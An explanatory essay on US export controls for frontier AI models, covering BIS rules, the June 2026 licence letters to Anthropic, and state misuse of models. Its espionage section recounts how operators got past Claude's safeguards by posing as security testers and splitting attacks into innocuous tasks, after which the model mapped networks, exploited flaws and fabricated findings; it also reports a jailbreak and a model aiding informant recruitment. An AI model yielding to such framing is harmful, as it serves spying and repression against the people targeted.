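# Export controls on frontier AI models and the argument for keeping them from authoritarian states

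## What it means to control access to an AI model

Export controls on AI models are government rules on who abroad may hold, use or copy a country's most capable AI systems. The debate centres on the United States and China. Together they control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what that concentration means for other countries. Washington restricted exports of chips in October 2022 and of trained model files in January 2025. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use the company's two strongest models.

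Supporters of controls argue that authoritarian governments, China's above all, would use frontier models for repression, espionage and war, and must not be the first to build much stronger AI. Opponents variously argue that the controls don't work, drive customers and allies to Chinese products, fuel a dangerous race, or place too much trust in one government.

All sides use the terms "frontier model" and "strong AI". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Strong AI, also called AGI, transformative AI or powerful AI, matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. Some US government texts from late 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, but only as a new name for AI in general. The export-control office's announcement, BIS (2026), applies it to ordinary data-centre chips.

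### Four ways to get the capability

A developer trains a model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. The weights are the expensive part, because producing a new set takes a large cluster of advanced chips. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model.

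A state laboratory in Hefei that does cyber work for the Chinese government might want the abilities of the best American model. It could try to get the model's weights by breaking into the developer's servers, recruiting an employee, or copying them from a data centre in a third country where the developer keeps them to serve nearby customers. A control on this route has to prevent even one copy from getting out, because a leaked copy can't be recalled. Once the laboratory has the weights on its own machines, it can train away the model's safeguards, and no American company will see how it uses the model.

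Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the laboratory would not need to steal it. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict the model before publication, and for every user, because a public download has no customer list to screen. It could impose that restriction only on its own companies. Several of the prominent open-weight models that Woodward and Rogoyski list are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, and no American rule about releasing weights would stop those from reaching Hefei.

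The laboratory could instead use the American model over the internet, as most customers do. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the weights stay with the provider, and the user sends requests through an app or an API (a connection between programs) and gets answers back. The laboratory needs only an account, which it could open in the name of a shell company in Singapore. To stop it, the provider has to know who its customers are and whom they work for, which is hard to establish. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that when the June 2026 order arrived, Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it shut off the two models for everybody.

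Hosted access has a great advantage for the controlling side because the provider can monitor it and end it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic could see this activity because the group was using accounts on its service. It could not have detected the activity if the group had been running the model from its own copy of the weights.

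A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The Hefei laboratory would use hosted access to send the American model a very large number of questions, then train its own model to give similar answers. It would not obtain the American weights, but it would have weights of its own that nobody else could switch off. Controls have to detect a pattern across many questions, because each question looks like ordinary use on its own. The laboratory can make that pattern harder to detect by spreading its questions over many accounts or buying the answers from a reseller.

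The laboratory could also build its own model from scratch, which takes engineers, data and a great deal of compute. To keep it from buying American chips, a control has to block shipments to front companies as well as direct shipments. BIS's *Framework* cites credible reports of Chinese firms buying through foreign subsidiaries. The control also has to stop China from making equivalent chips, which is why the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in the same month as the chips.

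Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the largest importers of American AI chips. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, judged in early 2026 that remote access had become one of the easiest routes for restricted buyers, for reasons set out in its *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. To close this route, the United States has to stop a foreign company from selling a service abroad on machines it already owns.

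The routes are connected because three of the four depend on chips. Stolen weights are of little use to a laboratory without the chips to run them, and a distilled model needs chips to train. Only hosted access works with an ordinary computer. Controls on compute therefore affect the other three routes, at least while the laboratory cannot get good chips in its own country.

### How the export rules work

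The legal framework for export controls predates frontier AI models. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

A dealer in Texas who wanted to sell the Hefei laboratory a server full of advanced AI chips would have to work through four steps.

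1. **The item.** The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and BIS keeps a numbered list of the sensitive ones. Advanced AI chips have the number 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090. The server is on the list.
2. **The export.** Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025), this means a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so an email can be an export as much as a crate can. The rules also follow an item afterwards, when someone sends it on from one foreign country to another or hands it over within one.
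3. **The destination, the user and the use.** BIS publishes a chart of countries, which shows whether a given kind of item needs a licence for a given place. Other rules look at who will use the item and for what. For advanced chips the buyer's headquarters matters too, so the laboratory gains nothing by ordering through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.
4. **The licence.** If the earlier steps lead to a licence requirement and no exception applies, the dealer must apply to BIS and wait.

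A licence requirement differs from a ban because BIS can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions. It can therefore apply the same rule strictly one year and loosely the next. In January 2026, licensing reopened a path for Nvidia, the American chip designer, to sell its H200 chip to China.

Export controls can also apply within the United States, through the deemed export rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, BIS treats this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Sharing it with a Chinese citizen on a work visa counts as an export to China. If the same person later became a Canadian citizen, it would count as an export to Canada. BIS's *Deemed Exports* describes an exemption for permanent residents of the United States. Because AI developers employ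 many foreign researchers, a control on a model can also restrict their own staff's access to it.

The second is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for named exports, without first having to publish a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that the Commerce Department usually writes privately to American makers of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular customers, often in China, and that a public restriction often follows. The letters are meant to be quick, but they leave other companies guessing about the criteria. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a letter of this kind, but it covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, rather than particular customers.

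### Why chips fit the scheme and hosted models mostly don't

Chips suit these four steps well. A chip is a physical object with measurable performance, so BIS can specify exactly which chips it means. It crosses a border at a particular moment, and the shipment has a sender and a recipient. BIS can even partly control renting, because the hardware remains a controlled item after it arrives. In November 2026 BIS used this to reach data centres abroad. If one starts to provide more than a set amount of compute to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its own licence. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for all of this. Its *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR, and had backed a bill, the Remote Access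 Security Act, to change that. Congress has not passed the bill.

Model weights are harder to fit into export controls. Sending a file abroad can in principle count as an export, but it is hard to define which files the controls should cover. The January 2025 rule covered closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations, which measures the effort that went into a model and only indirectly what it can do. (BIS withdrew that control in November 2026.) The larger difficulty is that weights can be copied for free and sent abroad without passing through customs.

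Published files are even harder to control. BIS does not apply the EAR to publicly available encryption software, such as free apps posted online, and the 2025 rule likewise did not restrict open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and open-source code. Their warning is fair, but the parallel is imperfect because anyone could run an encryption program on a home computer, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs much more powerful hardware.

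With hosted access, it is hard to say what is being exported, because the weights stay in a data centre in, say, Virginia, while the user in Hefei receives text. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and the industry built its business on those opinions. The letter to Anthropic instead treated access through an API as a "release" of something controlled. Mayer Brown calls this novel, and notes that the letter does not identify the item that the models are technology *for*, although the legal definition of technology requires one.

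Distillation is even harder to cover with export controls. The laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers, and ordinary answers about tax law or Python match no entry on the control list. The government would have to control access to the model that produces them, which leads back to the problem with hosted models.

### Which states count as authoritarian

An authoritarian state, in the ordinary sense, is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections. Political speeches and strategy papers tend to use the word this way. For instance, President Biden warned in his October 2024 national security memorandum on AI that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide".

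The export rules have no category for authoritarian states. For AI, they mostly rely on Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and add Macau. According to a note in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the list follows the State Department's embargoes, and the State Department's version prevails if the two differ. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most people who write about AI and authoritarian states have only China in mind.

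The three meanings come apart quickly:

- **Vietnam** is a one-party communist state. It left D:5 after Washington ended its arms embargo in 2016, as the National Law Review reported at the time. Its form of government had not changed.
- **The United Arab Emirates** has hereditary rulers and no party politics. BIS lists it nowhere in Group D, though it has made the country subject to a separate licence requirement for chips.
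- **Lebanon** holds contested parliamentary elections and is in D:5, as the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms.

Arguments for export controls may rest on opposition to authoritarian governments or on concern about a military rival of the United States, and these can justify refusing different countries. If no authoritarian government should have frontier AI, that is a reason to refuse the Emirates as well as China, but not Lebanon. If the concern is military rivalry, the argument against giving China access would still apply if China became a democracy. Many arguments for controls shift between these two concerns, so it's worth checking which one each argument relies on.

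### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust the American government with this power, but much of it is also about three factual questions.

The United States may not be able to withhold access, because it has to watch all four of the Hefei laboratory's routes and the laboratory needs only one to stay open. But the routes are not equally useful, and a laboratory left with a few thousand disguised accounts is worse off than one with the weights.

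Even if the controls hold, whether they slow China down depends on how much Chinese developers relied on American models and chips and how fast they can replace them. Controls might also speed up the replacement. Supporters hope to protect the American lead, meaning the time by which the best American models are ahead of China's, so a useful estimate of the controls' effect would be in months.

A lead of several months matters a great deal if the first country to reach strong AI can turn it into a lasting military or economic advantage. If the second country arrives half a year later and still has the same opportunities, the lead matters much less, and the drawbacks of the controls weigh more heavily against them.

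## What the United States has restricted since 2025

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS put model weights on its control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, was part of a much larger rule commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. Its threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, including fine-tuning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), BIS did not think any existing model had reached that threshold, but it expected the best models to reach it soon.

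Besides open-weight models, BIS exempted closed models made by giving an open-weight model a modest amount of extra training (up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10 per cent of the training, whichever was higher). It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most heavily trained open-weight model. The threshold could therefore rise without BIS doing anything. If Alibaba had published an open-weight model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, every closed American model below that figure would have become exempt. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to deny China something it doesn't already have, but it also let Chinese developers partly decide which models the American rule covered.

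A company with covered weights needed a licence to export them to any country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 partners for which BIS would presume approval, among them Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS would presume denial for everywhere else. It also claimed jurisdiction over weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to American rules, so a French developer using Nvidia hardware could have needed permission from BIS to export its own model.

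The rule sorted countries into three tiers for chips as well. The 18 partners were in the top tier, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau were in the bottom tier, and most of the world was in the middle, including India, Israel and the NATO members Poland and Portugal. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the limit for each middle-tier country as 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. BIS could double the limit for a government that committed to protecting the chips.

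BIS measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The country limit was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The rule also had an exception for small orders, which Export Compliance Daily puts at 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s.

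Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that industry and allied governments had protested. When it announced the rescission, BIS also warned that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies should treat the arrangement as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

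The entry for weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, but BIS never enforced it. There is no record of how licensing for weights works in practice, so both supporters and opponents have to argue about it from first principles.

### The companies' own limits

Because the weights rule was dormant and the EAR largely did not cover hosted access, the main legal barrier to Chinese customers using closed American models was the seller's terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their products, and neither list includes China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024.

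Anthropic's rule about location did little to stop a Chinese company with a subsidiary in Singapore, so in September 2025 it added a rule about ownership. It refuses any customer that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can require such companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could distill its models to improve their own. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rule, since some of the companies it excludes are building competing models.

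The ownership rule resembles BIS's headquarters test for chip buyers, but it is only a contract term. Anthropic can change it at any time, its competitors do not have to adopt it, and a customer who lies about its owners risks losing its account rather than prosecution under the EAR.

### The June 2026 letters

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. A developer may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before launch and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early (S&P Global, 2026). Some observers thought the order sensible but too weak, because no developer had to take part. On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s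 Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

Two days after the essay, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including to any foreign person anywhere. Under the EAR, foreign persons include every organisation incorporated outside the United States and everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, such as a German nurse working in Boston on a temporary visa.

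Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order, because it applied by nationality and a foreign national in Boston could connect from an American address. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including allied governments that were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

The reason Lutnick sent the letter is still disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, on Fable 5. He said the jailbreak amounted to a usable cyber weapon. The administration, he said, asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which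 invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

Anthropic, by contrast, described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities. The company said that the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a security researcher who saw the underlying work and called it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, saying, "It wasn't based on a phone call." When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

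According to one report, officials also acted because a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil or reverse-engineer it. This would be the more serious reason, but the evidence is thin. Hoefer notes that the account comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

Neither explanation fits the order very well. A jailbreak is as useful to criminals in the United States as to criminals abroad, so restricting only foreigners was an odd remedy. The government may have used this power simply because it was the quickest one available. Chinese access is a more natural subject for export controls, but it doesn't explain why Canadians lost access too.

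Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to treat other companies' comparable models the same way. This selective treatment is the best evidence of a political motive, but officials might also have acted selectively because they were responding in a hurry to the only model that had drawn a complaint.

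The government loosened the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not cover Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. In mid-July S&P Global still described the reversal as partial.

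### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the June letter on 16 June, so lawyers could see which powers Lutnick was relying on. He cited two:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

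The EAR provision concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would serve.

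More fundamentally, a developer may not be exporting anything when it lets a foreigner use a model. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers. BIS said in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one.

The Commerce Department's best reply would probably be that access to a hosted model releases the technology bit by bit, because users can distill the model. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing hosted models to object code, the translated form of source code that computers can run but people can hardly read. A patient engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release,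 it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a hosted model one.

This is a persuasive reading of the existing rules, but it is less reassuring as policy, because Anthropic says that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have already extracted abilities from its models through hosted access. If so, Congress may want to cover such access, which the present rules don't.

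Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's individual answers. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items. A model's working instructions for an attack on a computer network might meet that definition, and the user does receive them. But Lutnick's letter named two models and no category of answers. Under this theory, a ban on all foreign use would also make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

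He thinks the weights would be the easiest thing to bring under the EAR. But a control on them would affect only the developer's foreign employees, perhaps including the people best placed to repair the safeguards, and not ordinary users of a hosted model.

Sanctions law would not have given the government a stronger legal basis. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred the President from using it against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, makes this argument among others in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June. The company has employees in Canada who lost access to Fable 5, and it wants the court to strike down the order.

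Even if the courts found the order lawful, other developers would not know when to expect a similar one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models under agreements with the major developers, but as Hoefer points out, the government has never published which test results lead to which restrictions. He describes two standards it could adopt. It could restrict a model only when the model gives an adversary something new, which was in effect the test Anthropic wanted, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

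Hoefer takes the broader standard seriously because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean waiting too long. This argument is strong for weights but weaker for hosted models, since Anthropic turned two of them off in an evening. Shutting down a hosted model still leaves users with the answers they have already received, including any working exploits and any data they saved for distillation.

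The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off and that this one had no interagency review. An official who believed that a cyber weapon was on public sale would not want to wait for three other departments, but skipping their review also let one department withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people on evidence that outsiders could not check.

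At the same hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary order of 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order. On the day of the second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of trusted partners first. The pre-release review is still formally voluntary, but a developer that skips it now has reason to fear receiving a similar letter.

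### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

BIS next issued an interim final rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale read this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

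The rule finally deleted entry 4E091, the country tiers and the limits on chips. In their place, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls what foreign data centres do with American chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS decides applications case by case.

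The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate of about 750. Either number is small for frontier training. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a fairly ordinary rate, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a company order without a licence.

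BIS counts the power of linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between two connected buildings. A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be enough for running models or small experiments, but awkward for training a large model.

BIS also counts compute used by customers outside China who train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centres run by American operators. An American developer that served its own model to large Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia could therefore come under the rule, while the same service from Virginia would not. This is the closest the published rules now come to controlling hosted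 access, and they do so only through the location of the chips.

The rule exempts compute that only runs commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show a user. If the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS, ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, could use the exemption to rent chips abroad for ranking videos, but not for generating them.

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it sees a high risk that the chips will end up with prohibited users. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

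Exporters have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If its operator can't or won't tell them, BIS presumes the exporter knew about a prohibited use. An operator that was already supplying Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

BIS maintains that some of these arrangements were always illegal. In October 2023 it banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It now interprets that phrase to cover a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the compute, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks this as the discovery of a rule that nobody had noticed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The 2023 wording did not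 mention rented compute, so a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice about computing capacity has a fair complaint.

### What binds an American developer in December 2026

The control list currently has no entry for model weights. A developer may publish its weights for anyone to download, as it could under the Diffusion Rule. If it keeps them closed and sends a copy abroad, the general rules on users and uses still apply. It would need a licence to knowingly send a copy to a Chinese military-intelligence body, but ordinarily not to send one to a bank in Frankfurt.

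The rules on hosted access are less certain. No published rule requires a licence to let a foreigner use a model hosted on a server in the United States, and BIS's old advisory opinions suggest that none is needed. But BIS has claimed the power to require one by private letter, and has published no standard that would let a developer predict whether its next model will prompt such a letter. For Mythos 5, the exemptions of 26 June covered only selected partners and staff, and the licence requirement still applied to other foreign users.

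In most cases, then, it is still the companies' own terms that bar openly Chinese customers. BIS could give developers more certainty by publishing technical criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for technologies it has not yet classified.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the November rule a stronger legal basis. It would not by itself restrict any model, because BIS would still have to decide which models to control. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

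## The case that authoritarian governments would use the models to repress, spy and fight

The most immediate argument for restricting the models applies even if no one ever builds strong AI. It starts from the fact that older dictatorships were limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance. Someone had to listen to tapped phones, read letters and decide whose names went on a list. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million. Such staff cost money, and some leak information, stall or change sides.

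A language model can do much of the reading, translating and sorting that human enforcers do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, predicts repression on a far greater scale once governments no longer depend on those enforcers. The same model can find flaws in software or write guidance code for a rocket, so a government that obtains it for one purpose has it for the others. Those who make this argument conclude that whoever supplies the model shares responsibility for what the government does with it.

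Nearly all the evidence on how authoritarian governments use American language models comes from reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on accounts they have banned. Only the companies can see the conversations, so outsiders can't check most of their counts or attributions. The reports also make the companies' models look powerful and their monitoring look effective. The companies pick out the most notable cases among the users they caught, so nobody can tell from the reports how common such use is.

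### Surveillance with fewer people

The best evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government keep control comes from facial recognition cameras in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with local records of unrest, and found that local authorities bought more of the technology after protests in their area. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places could not show whether the technology worked. The economists instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest on a given day. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

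This supports the claim that AI can replace some human watching. It doesn't show that an American supplier matters, because Chinese firms sold the systems. The economists also found that firms with these contracts later developed more products for commercial customers, so police demand helped build a domestic industry.

The Chinese users whom OpenAI caught in 2025 were mostly using ChatGPT to draft paperwork. One, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority. The user did not ask for the software itself. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes such cases as individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. OpenAI could not establish whether any agency used the proposed system.

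Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a single operator who appears to have run an intelligence desk on religious affairs for the Chinese state. The operator had Claude turn sources in several languages into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The templates included sections for each target's scandals and anything else that could serve as leverage. According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office, which produced thousands of investigations a month. If so, AI reduced the staff needed for this work, as supporters of export controls predict.

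Another operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants among people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and played the part of an expert checking whether the deception was convincing. It refused several of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic thinks the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, but has low confidence in this.

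In Iran, a unit linked to the security services analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Just reading the tweets, at ten seconds each, would have taken one person about eleven working weeks.

The evidence on staffing is mixed. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. They recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) matches some of the user's claims to real posts, but officials reporting to their superiors have good reason to exaggerate.

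Much of the repression in those status reports was physical. Police interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, and plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. A government with good models may need fewer clerks and translators to find its critics, but it still needs officers willing to go to their homes.

### Espionage and the GTG-1002 campaign

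The best-documented case of a state using an American model to spy is the September 2025 campaign by the Chinese group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Its roughly thirty targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own.

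A human operator entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, but stopped for a human to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords and tried them on other machines, and a human again had to approve using the more sensitive passwords. Claude then searched the databases it had reached, sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service and wrote a summary, from which a human chose what to steal.

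Anthropic gives times for two of these stages. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the human two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the human five to twenty minutes. Overall, the company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Anthropic estimated that figure, Claude's share of the work in this campaign, from the pace and volume of requests. It doesn't measure how much more the group achieved than it would have without Claude, since hackers have long automated parts of their work with ordinary scripts. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The tools were mostly open-source programs that any security tester could download, and the outside analysts whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite thought the coordination and volume were what was new.

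Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims, which must have taken up some of the time it saved them. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These limits may not last. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested whether models could break into a simulated company network. In the eighteen months to March 2026, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt. None finished it, and their activity was usually noisy enough for defenders to notice.

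In 2026 Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking group that had automated one of the slower parts of espionage, reworking malware once security software recognises it. Malware makers normally have to do this by hand, but the group had AI agents watch for detections, then modify and rebuild the malware until it passed unnoticed. Anthropic counted more than twenty targeted organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking operation. The group also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart.

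### Weapons and military buyers

Anthropic also reported six cases of weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One Chinese user, whom Anthropic links to research institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and calculated which to suppress first. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and Patriot missile batteries.

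Another Chinese user had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, apparently for sale to the Chinese navy. After each draft, Claude played a hostile reviewer and the user revised the text to address its criticisms.

The Yemeni group used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing guidance code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. In all the weapons design cases, the users already had the hardware and some expertise. Claude saved them engineering time, which is a real contribution, but a smaller one than enabling someone to build a weapon they could not otherwise have built.

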